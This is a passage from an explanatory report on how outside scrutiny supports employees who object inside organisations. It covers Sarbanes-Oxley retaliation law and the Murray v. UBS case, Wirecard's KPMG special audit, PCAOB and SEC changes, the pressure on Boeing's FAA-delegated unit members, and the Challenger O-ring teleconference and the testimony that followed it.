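Defence lawyers blamed weak complaints, and they may have been partly right, since anyone who has lost a job can file one at little expense. The counts also leave out settlements, which employers have most reason to offer when the employee's case is strong. And a law can deter retaliation even if few employees win cases under it. But Moberly also found that officials had read the Act's protections narrowly, which weak complaints would not explain. An accountant deciding whether to object in 2005 would have been unwise to rely on the Labor Department for protection.

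Trevor Murray's case shows how long a claim can take even when a jury believes the employee. Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities at the Swiss bank UBS and told a supervisor that the trading desk was pressing for more favourable reports. UBS dismissed Murray in February 2012. A jury found for Murray in 2017, but in 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required proof that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent".

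The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in February 2024. An employee has to show only that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee even without the report. This matters because hostility is hard to prove, and a manager may dismiss a whistleblower without malice, just because the objections are slowing down the work.

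The Supreme Court did not decide whether the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" correctly, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The judge had told the jury that the term covered anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss. In February 2025 a divided panel of the Second Circuit ruled that this was too loose, and that the whistleblowing must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. Murray lost the $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills, and faced a new trial, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Murray argued in a petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), that eight other circuits used the looser definition, but the Court declined to hear the case on November 24, 2025. Eight years after the first trial, Murray's lawyer told Claims Journal that they would carry on (*Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s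 Jury Award*, 2025).

Employees throughout the United States are therefore better off on intent, but those in the Second Circuit, which includes Wall Street, have a harder time proving causation than employees elsewhere. The difference probably matters most when an employee has good evidence of a motive but no email connecting the report to the dismissal.

### Wirecard and the special audit

The German payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in 2020, was never subject to Sarbanes-Oxley. German companies of its kind have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that oversees it. Wirecard's supervisory board had no audit committee until 2019, so its case is a useful test of what happens to a complaint when a company has no such committee.

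In early 2018, an employee in Singapore told Pav Gill, Wirecard's senior lawyer for the Asia-Pacific region, that colleagues were faking contracts and revenue. Gill and the compliance staff opened an inquiry and brought in a Singapore law firm, which by May had found signs of forgery and false accounting. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, then took control of the inquiry, and it stalled. Gill left under pressure in September, and the documents reached the Financial Times, which published the allegations in January 2019.

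Outside scrutiny helped the company at first. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned investors for two months from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. EY, which had passed Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, passed the 2018 accounts in April 2019.

In October 2019 the newspaper published further documents suggesting that much of Wirecard's business with partner companies did not exist. Wirecard claimed that these partners processed payments for it where it had no licence, and they supposedly produced most of its profit. Under pressure from investors, the supervisory board hired KPMG for a special audit. KPMG reported on April 28, 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 was real. Wirecard had supplied documents late or not at all, and the partners had not cooperated. KPMG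 also lacked adequate proof that a trustee held about €1 billion for Wirecard.

EY, which was auditing the 2019 accounts, then asked two banks in the Philippines for confirmation, and the banks replied that the documents showing Wirecard's money were false. On June 18 EY refused to sign the accounts. About €1.9 billion was missing, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

KPMG had an advantage over EY because it had a different question to answer. An annual auditor like EY judges the accounts as a whole and tests a selection of the figures. KPMG had to find out whether particular revenue existed, and it could say that it did not know. EY could have refused an opinion in earlier years, but doing so can cut off a company's credit, and few auditors will risk destroying a client over a doubt. KPMG's appointment was no more independent, because Wirecard's managers did not formally choose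 EY either. German shareholders elect the annual auditor, and the supervisory board engages it.

At Wirecard, as at WorldCom, KPMG had no earlier opinion to defend, and it demanded better evidence. The Financial Times later reported that EY had relied for years on the trustee and Wirecard for proof of cash in Singapore, without asking the bank. Publishing the report also mattered, because anyone could then compare it with Wirecard's statement to investors six days earlier that KPMG had found no evidence of false accounting.

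Even so, KPMG could not compel anyone to hand over documents, and it did not prove the fraud. Its special audit began about 17 months after the law firm's findings, and only after the allegations had reached the press. The audit vindicated Gill, but he had already lost his job, and it gave him no leverage over the decision to bury the inquiry.

### Are the channels a formality?

A company could satisfy much of section 301 with a telephone number and a written policy. The Act sets no deadline for examining a complaint and does not require anyone to tell the complainant what happened. Its independence test for audit committee members covers fees and corporate ties, so an old friend of the chief executive can pass it. Committee members also work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from its managers. If those managers filter out complaints, the committee can honestly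 report that it has received none.

In the committees' defence, somebody has to filter complaints. Many are mistaken or concern personal disputes, and a committee that investigated them all would have time for little else. Its successes are also hard to see, since a wrong entry that the company corrects before publication causes no scandal. Famous frauds therefore make audit committees look worse than they are. A written complaint also prevents directors from claiming later that they did not know.

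The WorldCom case supports both sides. Even before the Act, the company's audit committee acted quickly once Cooper brought it evidence, but it had paid little attention while the fraud grew. Under Section 301, a complaint can reach the committee's agenda, and the finance chief no longer controls the auditor whom the committee will consult. This is a real gain for an employee with proof, but one who has only a suspicion still needs someone to investigate it, and in most companies that will be internal audit.

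### Section 404 and the audit regulator in 2026

An SEC proposal from May 2026 would withdraw some of this support from employees of smaller companies. It would require an auditor's report on internal controls only for the largest companies. Ho reports in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* that the threshold would rise from $700 million to $2 billion of public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. The SEC aims to make it cheaper to become and remain a listed company. Management would still have to assess its own controls.

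The SEC estimates that under its proposed changes, only 19.2% of about 6,000 companies would still need the auditor's report, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Those companies account for 93.5% of the total public float, so most of the market would stay covered for investors. But at the other companies, only management would have assessed the controls, and its assessment is of little use to an accountant arguing with management. Many small companies are already exempt, but about 60% of those that now need the report would become exempt too, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*.

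The center represents audit firms, which could lose more than $400 million in fees under the plan, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor with no such stake, also opposes the plan in its current form. Georgiev argues that Congress meant lighter rules for new companies to be temporary and that the SEC would make them the permanent norm for most companies. The proposal was still pending in the autumn.

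The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Internal critics seldom deal with the PCAOB directly, but it can still affect how auditors treat them, because a firm that dismisses a complaint may have to explain its decision to an inspector.

The PCAOB depends on the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out PCAOB chair Erica Williams in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC replaced most of the board and chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner, as chairman (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). CFO Dive reported a 9.4% cut in the 2026 budget, to $362 million, and a 52% cut in the chairman's pay. The PCAOB has asked for $350 million for 2027, about 12% less than its 2025 budget.

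The PCAOB's rules are changing too. In June it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, as Law360 reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC approved amendments to the quality control standard on November 2, and the standard takes effect on December 15, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

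The board's new five-year strategy directs its investigators towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is a sensible use of a shrinking budget, but an internal critic needs the auditor to listen before the damage occurs. An audit firm that ignores a warning will have less reason to fear an investigation if no loss follows.

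## Has FAA oversight protected the Boeing engineers who certify aircraft?

Sarbanes-Oxley gives little help to an engineer who thinks an aircraft is unsafe, but about 1,000 Boeing employees can refuse an approval on the FAA's behalf, a power nobody at WorldCom or Enron had. The FAA must approve every new airliner design, and every finished aircraft, before an airline can carry passengers in it. Under delegated certification, it lets manufacturers' own employees do much of this work. The American scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005, and employees who make approvals under it are called unit members.

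### What unit members sign and who pays them

According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the manufacturer has to show that a product complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. A unit member makes that finding for the FAA.

Suppose a Boeing engineer calculates that a redesigned bracket can bear the load the regulations require. A unit member checks the calculation, perhaps watches a test, and then approves the design or sends it back. Other unit members inspect parts and finished aircraft on the factory floor. The unit's work supports both type certificates, which approve a design, and airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a particular aircraft is fit to fly.

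Boeing pays its unit members and decides their promotions. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the February 2024 report of an expert panel ordered by Congress, found that the supervisor who controlled an engineering unit member's pay and career also took part in the yearly assessment of the member's work for the FAA. A member who held up a project could therefore need a raise from a supervisor who wanted it finished.

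Before the recent reforms, unit members had no reliable way to take a concern to the FAA. They could raise it with Boeing managers, who might not pass it on. The House committee found that unit members had several times raised problems with the 737 MAX inside the company but had not told the FAA, because no rule required them to.

One concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2015 a unit member asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could trigger it. One did on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

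### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. The FAA has too few staff to check every drawing and part, and the people who know most about a new aircraft tend to work for the company designing it. On large airliners, employees in the companies' delegated units have handled more than 90% of the certification work for decades, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*.

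Defenders of the system can point to a strong safety record. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines made more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and one passenger died in an accident during that whole period.

This record is weaker evidence for delegation than it appears. It covers only US airlines, so it leaves out the deaths on Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. Better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed to the record, and it does not show how much delegation contributed. The House committee argued that the record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

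Congress's investigators did not object to delegation itself. The FAA had meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. On the MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%). The committee and other investigations concluded that the FAA should have kept some of those tasks.

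Heavy delegation also makes it harder for dissenters to find informed allies at the FAA. The fewer tasks the agency keeps, the fewer of its own specialists have studied the system a unit member has doubts about. But ending delegation would hurt dissenters as well, because a unit member's refusal can stop a project, whereas an ordinary engineer can only advise against it. The FAA would also have to recruit experts to replace the unit members, and its expert panel found that both the agency and Boeing were already losing experienced people.

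### Warnings inside Boeing

Two well-known objections to decisions on the 737 MAX went to managers who also had to manage costs or schedules. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on the MAX's flight deck, favoured adding synthetic airspeed, a system already used on Boeing's 787. It estimates an aircraft's speed from other measurements, which helps expose a faulty sensor. After the second crash, Ewbank alleged in an internal complaint, reported by the Seattle Times in October 2019, that managers had rejected the system because of its cost and because pilots might need more training. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would need little training to fly the MAX. Ewbank accepted that nobody could be sure the system would have prevented the crashes.

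Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, told the House committee in December 2019 that he had written to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 to warn that exhausted workers and late parts were causing mistakes. He recommended stopping the production line until it had recovered. Boeing kept it running, and the first MAX crashed four months later.

Investigators mainly blamed the crashes on Boeing's design of MCAS, so stopping the production line might not have prevented them. But later findings supported the warning about the factory in Pierson's email. In 2024 the FAA found hundreds of violations of quality rules at Renton and at the supplier that built the 737's fuselage.

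In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the unit members surveyed said they had experienced "undue pressure", meaning interference by managers with their independent judgement. According to Stars and Stripes, about a third worried about interference and about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior Boeing officials later played down these concerns in interviews with the committee's staff. By the time of the survey, the FAA had handed Boeing most of the certification work on the MAX, so it was relying heavily on these employees' judgement.

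### How the FAA overruled its own specialists

The FAA does not always act on the concerns it receives. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described two cases in which senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. On the MAX, experts feared that fragments from a bursting engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. On the 787, experts objected when Boeing removed some of the wing's protection against lightning.

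Many FAA staff thought the problem went beyond two cases. In February 2020 a contractor, the MITRE Corporation, delivered a draft report on safety culture in the FAA's Aviation Safety Organization. Nearly half of the staff surveyed disagreed that the FAA based its safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure. In the service that certifies aircraft, 54% thought the agency delegated work inappropriately, and 56% thought that too much outside influence was affecting safety. MITRE concluded that the central problem was how senior leaders responded to pressure from industry.

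Four years later, FAA employees told the expert panel about cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both a unit member and the FAA team overseeing Boeing, without consulting either. Enron's managers had similarly bypassed Carl Bass by complaining to his superiors at Andersen.

This seriously weakens outside scrutiny as a source of leverage. An FAA specialist may agree with the unit member, but Boeing has little to fear if FAA managers can overrule the specialist and the warning goes no further. The specialist may need an outside ally too. In the two cases that the House committee described, the specialists' objections became public because Congress was investigating the FAA.

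FAA managers are sometimes right to overrule specialists, because experts disagree and some will ask for costly changes that add little safety. Neither the rudder cable nor the lightning protection caused the MAX crashes. The panel recommended requiring FAA managers to consult the oversight team before they decide a disputed point, but it did not suggest giving specialists a veto.

### What Congress changed in 2020

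Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Federal law now forbids supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. Interference means harassment, threats or other blatant behaviour meant to influence the member, or other duties that conflict with the FAA work. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid a unit member to talk to FAA staff.

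The Act also requires the FAA to assign expert advisers to unit members at the makers of large airliners and their engines. Tom Galantowicz, who then led Boeing's ODA, told Aviation Week that every Boeing unit member had been matched with a named person at the FAA. Under policies the FAA introduced in 2022, Boeing must investigate every allegation of interference and report the result to the agency.

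These changes should increase the chance that the FAA hears of a concern in time. They do much less to reduce the unit member's dependence on Boeing, which still sets the member's pay and investigates any complaint first. The definition of interference also covers a manager shouting at a member more clearly than it covers a disappointing appraisal the following year.

### What the surveys show

The FAA began checking on unit members soon after the law passed. Levin reports in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that the agency interviewed Boeing employees between May and July 2021, and that 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. One said the company's culture treated them as a rubber stamp. Ian Won, who ran the FAA office that oversees Boeing, wrote to the company that its culture seemed to discourage open communication with the agency.

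But the FAA had interviewed only 32 people, so the 35% represents about 11 of them. Even if the agency had picked them at random, the true share among all unit members could have been from about 20% to 52%. The interviews are good evidence that the problem persisted after the MAX investigations, but not of how common it was. Won planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 employees in the unit.

Boeing has published larger surveys. It ran the 2019 survey itself and hired an outside firm, Integrity Lab, to run the 2022 survey, using questions developed with the FAA. Later figures come from Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report*.

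| Year | Response | Reported interference | Feared retaliation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% | Aviation Week |
| 2022 | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% | Aviation Week |
| 2023 | – | 12.1% | – | Boeing |
| 2024 | 67% of more than 900 | 8.9% | – | Boeing |
| 2025 | 62% of more than 900 | – | – | Boeing |

Dashes mark figures missing from these accounts. The 2019 figure is uncertain because The Spokesman-Review put the share reporting undue pressure that year at 44%.

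The steepest fall, between 2019 and 2022, is the hardest to interpret because the surveyor and the questions changed. Unit members perceived a more modest improvement. In 2022, 49.4% thought interference was becoming less of a problem, 5.6% thought it was getting worse, and the rest saw no change. The smaller fall from 13.9% in 2022 to 8.9% in 2024 is more convincing.

For 2025, Boeing reported a statistically significant improvement since 2022 but gave no percentage. The figure had already fallen by 2024, so the 2025 result could be better or worse than the previous year's.

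Fear of retaliation fell more slowly than reported interference, and nearly a quarter of respondents in 2022 still expressed some. The true share may be higher, because people who fear retaliation may avoid the survey. Boeing's questionnaire asked about location and job function, so a member in a small office might worry about being recognised.

The 8.9% in 2024 is a low percentage, but it represents more than 50 people who believed that someone had interfered with them during the previous year. Some of them may have mistaken a legitimate technical argument for pressure. The expert panel heard that members and design engineers sometimes disagreed about the difference between the two, and that some had become reluctant to discuss compliance with each other.

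### The two engineers who won

In a dispute that began in 2022, FAA support changed Boeing's decision but did not protect the people who had pushed for the change. Boeing was fitting new electronics to its 777 and 787 aircraft, and two unit members insisted that it redo earlier analysis of the on-board computer networks to account for newer FAA guidance. Managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. The managers had an arguable case, because FAA guidance of this kind describes one accepted way to comply and is not binding.

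After about six months the FAA backed the two engineers, and Boeing redid the work. Both engineers received negative performance reviews in mid-2023, according to *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* (Gates, 2024). Such reviews affect raises, promotions and the risk of layoff. The engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), said that the two reviews were identical and that the manager who wrote them admitted marking both engineers down at the request of the 777 and 787 managers who had lost the argument.

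Boeing said its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation or interference. One engineer left the company. The other filed an internal complaint, and Boeing told him that the matter did not meet the legal threshold for interference or the legal definition of retaliation. Boeing reported the complaint to the FAA, as the new rules required, but refused to show the report to the union, which needed it to appeal the review. In April 2024 the FAA said it was investigating.

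The union was a party to the dispute, and its account of the manager's admission is contested. If that account is right, the system worked as Congress intended until the FAA made its decision, but failed afterward. The FAA could tell Boeing to redo an analysis, but it had no say in performance reviews. Other unit members could see what had happened to the two engineers, and may be less willing to spend six months arguing that an analysis is out of date.

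### What the expert panel found

The expert panel had more access than the union. It reviewed seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and conducted more than 250 interviews at six sites. Its findings are about how the system worked and what employees believed, because it did not set out to count cases of retaliation.

Boeing had by then moved engineering unit members under supervisors with certification experience, and the FAA's panel judged that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But some remained, especially in setting pay and in ranking employees for furlough. Some members hardly dealt with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Others said that after they raised a concern, they were reassigned without having asked to be, or their managers behaved differently. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise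 safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* added that some employees had missed an expected raise after speaking up.

Boeing's reporting channels also had problems. Managers could be asked to investigate reports from parts of the company where they decided employees' pay. Employees doubted that the company's anonymous system, Speak Up, was really anonymous, and many preferred to tell their manager, who might not record the concern. The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its protections for unit members worked, but Boeing supplied none.

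The FAA also sometimes made unit members' position harder. Its staff had good working relationships with them and occasionally asked them about matters outside their delegated work, such as suppliers or problems with aircraft already in service. This could help the FAA find things that Boeing had not told it, but it also turned members into informants on their employer without any extra protection. The panel recommended that the FAA stop pressing them for such information.

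The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel had given Boeing six months to produce a plan. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a senator credited FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker with cutting this to 90 days.

Boeing has since stopped assigning a Speak Up report to the direct manager of the person who filed it, and that person can now track its progress. The number of reports more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Boeing takes this as a sign of trust, although more problems or more publicity could also increase reporting. An ombudsperson, whose office predates the panel's report, gives unit members confidential help and reports twice a year to a board committee.

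The union wanted stronger protection. In an April 2024 memo, SPEEA (2024) wrote that it had again proposed a partnership with Boeing to ensure that employees' concerns were properly investigated and that those who raised them were protected from retaliation. Boeing had not yet replied.

### The door plug and the fine

On January 5, 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, the cover over an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight and ineffective inspections and audits by the FAA. The FAA had been auditing the factory before the accident, but it looked harder afterward and identified hundreds of quality violations from September 2023 to February 2024 at Renton and at the fuselage factory of Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems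 in Wichita, Kansas. These findings supported employees who had been complaining about quality, which the earlier audits had not done.

The FAA also found that a Boeing employee from outside the ODA had pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for this and the other violations, including two cases in which Boeing had presented unairworthy aircraft for certification (FAA, 2025).

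This happened about three years after the 2020 law and after Boeing had reorganised its unit members. It shows that the FAA can find out about such pressure and punish the company, which is more than the 2016 survey led to at the time. One case cannot show how often the pressure occurs. The announcement did not reveal whether the member gave in or what happened to either employee afterwards.

Boeing paid the full $3.1 million fine in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters (*Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of Boeing, had already called the fine a cost of doing business. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, so a larger penalty would probably require a change in the law. The House Committee on Transportation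 and Infrastructure put Boeing's 2018 gross profit at nearly $20 billion, a rate at which the company would earn back the fine in about an hour and a half.

Earlier penalties had not ended the problem either. Boeing paid $12 million under a settlement that took effect in 2016, after the FAA found that unit members who should have represented the agency had been representing the company. The settlement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA from advocating for Boeing. The FAA later alleged that employees in two ODA units reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019, and that managers put undue pressure on unit members from September 2018 to May 2019. In February 2021, the agency fined Boeing $5.4 million for failing to meet the terms of the settlement and another $1.2 million over interference with unit members on the 787.

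Production limits are a bigger threat to Boeing than fines. After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and by the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit to 47. The difference of nine aircraft a month is worth far more to Boeing than any of these fines. But the FAA imposed the limit because of the accident and the state of the factory, so a manager who pressures one unit member over one aircraft has little reason to expect a similar limit.

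### Boeing regains its authority

In 2019, after the second MAX crash, the FAA took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025, the same month it proposed the fine, the FAA let Boeing issue the certificates again in alternate weeks. On July 17, 2026, it announced that Boeing could certify all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft starting the following week (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

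Over eight months of alternating weeks, the FAA found similar production quality whether its own inspectors or Boeing's unit members issued the certificates. This is good evidence that unit members can judge aircraft as well as government inspectors can. It is weaker evidence that they can resist pressure, because people at Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that the company's authority depended on them. Managers in a hurry had a stronger reason to leave unit members alone during those months than they do now.

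The FAA will continue to inspect Boeing's factories. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford expects inspectors to have more time to catch defects early in production. That could help unit members, since managers have less reason to press them for a signature when an aircraft has fewer defects. Bedford also told Reuters that the FAA wanted to collaborate more with Boeing on decisions without softening its requirements. After the rudder cable case, FAA specialists may want to know whether they will be included in those decisions.

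When the Boeing employee pushed the unit member to sign off on a non-compliant MAX, the FAA was still issuing the final certificate for every MAX, so a government inspector could still have stopped the delivery. Now a unit member whose salary Boeing sets issues the final certificate for most MAX and 787 aircraft.

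## How did the Challenger inquiry help the engineers who had objected?

NASA cleared its own space shuttle launches on the advice of its contractors, so an engineer who thought a launch was unsafe had no outside regulator like the FAA to turn to. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning but were overruled. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, then investigated, and several of the engineers used it to make their objections known.

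### Why cold mattered

Thiokol sent each booster to Florida in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint. At ignition, the pressure inside the rocket bent the metal and opened the joint slightly, so the first ring had to move across its groove and seal the gap almost at once. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, had divided ignition into stages. A ring that sealed within 170 milliseconds would very probably hold. After 330 milliseconds, failure became much more likely because the second ring might no longer be a reliable backup.

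Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to spring back. In 1985 Thiokol compressed O-rings, released them, and timed their recovery. At 100°F the ring never lost contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The tests left out the gas pressure that pushes the ring into place in a real rocket, so they did not prove that a cold joint would leak.

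### The teleconference

On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, soot had got past the first O-ring. Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at 53°F. The forecast for Challenger's launch time was about 26°F, and on the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. The engineers had no experience with O-rings colder than that and could not say at what temperature the joint would fail.

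Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. They also objected that soot had passed the O-rings on a flight at 75°F, not just on a cold one. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was much blacker and more widespread, but when asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't.

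Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately but took half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, repeated their warnings until they saw that the managers were not listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to a first-person account published by the Online Ethics Center, only the four senior executives voted. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

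Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster motor project, was at Kennedy with Mulloy and Reinartz. During the break he had suggested launching in the afternoon, when he expected temperatures of 48 to 50°F, but the NASA managers told him they had already ruled that out because of conditions at an emergency landing site overseas. When NASA asked for Thiokol's new recommendation in writing, McDonald refused to sign it, and his superior in Utah, Joseph Kilminster, signed instead. McDonald's testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) is more modest than some later accounts. He denied that Kilminster had overruled him and said he had wanted the engineers who understood the problem to make the decision and the recommendation to come from the plant.

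McDonald then gave the NASA managers three reasons to cancel: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and seas so rough that the ships sent to recover the boosters were heading for shore. He added that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. The managers promised to pass on his concerns. But when Mulloy and Reinartz called Arnold Aldrich, a more senior shuttle manager from Houston, they discussed the ice and the ships and left out the O-rings.

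Nobody from NASA headquarters or Houston had joined the teleconference, and neither had anyone from outside NASA and its contractor. No outside body would have heard of the objection before the launch, so there was almost no chance that overriding it would have timely consequences. McDonald tried to use the prospect of outside scrutiny by mentioning a board of inquiry. But there would be an inquiry only if the launch went wrong, so the threat could work only on a manager who already took the warning seriously, and Mulloy and Hardy did not expect the launch to go wrong.

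### Three ways to reach the commission

McDonald got his chance on February 10, at a closed session of the commission in Washington. NASA had brought him along with three other Thiokol employees. Sally Ride, an astronaut and physicist on the commission, asked whether NASA had internal documents about O-rings at low temperatures. Mulloy then described the teleconference. He said that Thiokol had pointed out the launch would be outside its experience, and that everyone had concluded there was no problem. He did not mention that Thiokol had first recommended against launching.

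McDonald supplied the missing fact a few minutes later, and Rogers asked him to stand up and repeat it more loudly. This is the best documented of the three episodes because the Rogers Commission published the transcript, which is less dramatic than later versions. In The Salt Lake Tribune's obituary of McDonald, he stands up with shaking hands and says that the engineers were pressured and overruled, and Rogers immediately clears the room. In the transcript, Mulloy told Rogers that McDonald wanted to speak, McDonald said that "we" had changed position because much of the data was inconclusive, and the questioning went on for some time before a short recess. Rogers warned that part of McDonald's account was hearsay, since McDonald had not been in Utah for the managers' discussion.

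Still, the commission acted on McDonald's statements, and four days later read them back to the people who had made the launch decision. *Voyage Into History* (Harwood, 1986) reports that the commission soon announced that the launch process "may have been flawed" and asked NASA to keep those involved off its own investigating teams. The commission also gave participants a deadline for handing over personal notes and memoranda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Trying to Reconstruct Launching Dispute*. McDonald could not have done any of this from inside Thiokol. Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, later called his intervention the turning point of the inquiry.

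In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalls that company lawyers told witnesses to answer only yes or no and to volunteer nothing. Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald ignored this advice when they testified on February 14. About five days later, Boisjoly gave a commissioner a packet of memos and activity reports, which upset the company's lawyer. The account of the lawyers relies on Boisjoly's word, and he wrote it after leaving work on bad terms. Thiokol maintained that it had told its employees to speak the truth.

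The memos are much stronger evidence than later recollections because they date from before the accident. After a disaster, anyone can claim to have predicted it. McDonald, for example, made his notes on the teleconference after the accident. But Boisjoly had warned his managers in July 1985 that a joint failure could kill people. That October Robert Ebeling, who managed Thiokol's small O-ring task force, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that others were delaying the task force's work by every possible means.

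The third route was secret and is the least well documented. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, told Popular Mechanics that Ride had silently handed him a NASA document showing that O-rings grew stiffer as they got colder. The NASA employees who had given it to her could have lost their jobs, and she trusted Kutyna not to expose them or her. Kutyna passed the tip to Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, who showed on television that O-ring rubber loses its springiness in ice water. Kutyna kept Ride's role secret until after her death in 2012, according to the blog post *Who Discovered Why The Challenger Exploded?*.

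This story depends on Kutyna's memory of an exchange that no one else witnessed, and nobody has named the NASA source. The commission's transcript offers some support, since on February 10 Ride asked about cold O-rings and Feynman said he had seen data on how they responded at different temperatures. The blog post goes too far in crediting Ride with discovering why Challenger exploded, because Thiokol's engineers had been worried about cold since early 1985. If Kutyna is right, Ride gave someone at NASA a safe way to get the evidence to a person who could use it.

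The commission let people approach it directly, but not everyone at NASA accepted this. McDonald testified that Mulloy came into his office, slammed the door, and demanded to know why he was giving the commission information without going through his management or NASA. Mulloy disputed the tone and the details, saying he had wanted to know why McDonald claimed to have kept protesting after the teleconference. Mulloy denied that McDonald had done so, but agreed that he had asked why McDonald was going around his management and the customer, NASA. Keel pointed out that the commission had never told witnesses to send information through management.

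### What happened to their jobs

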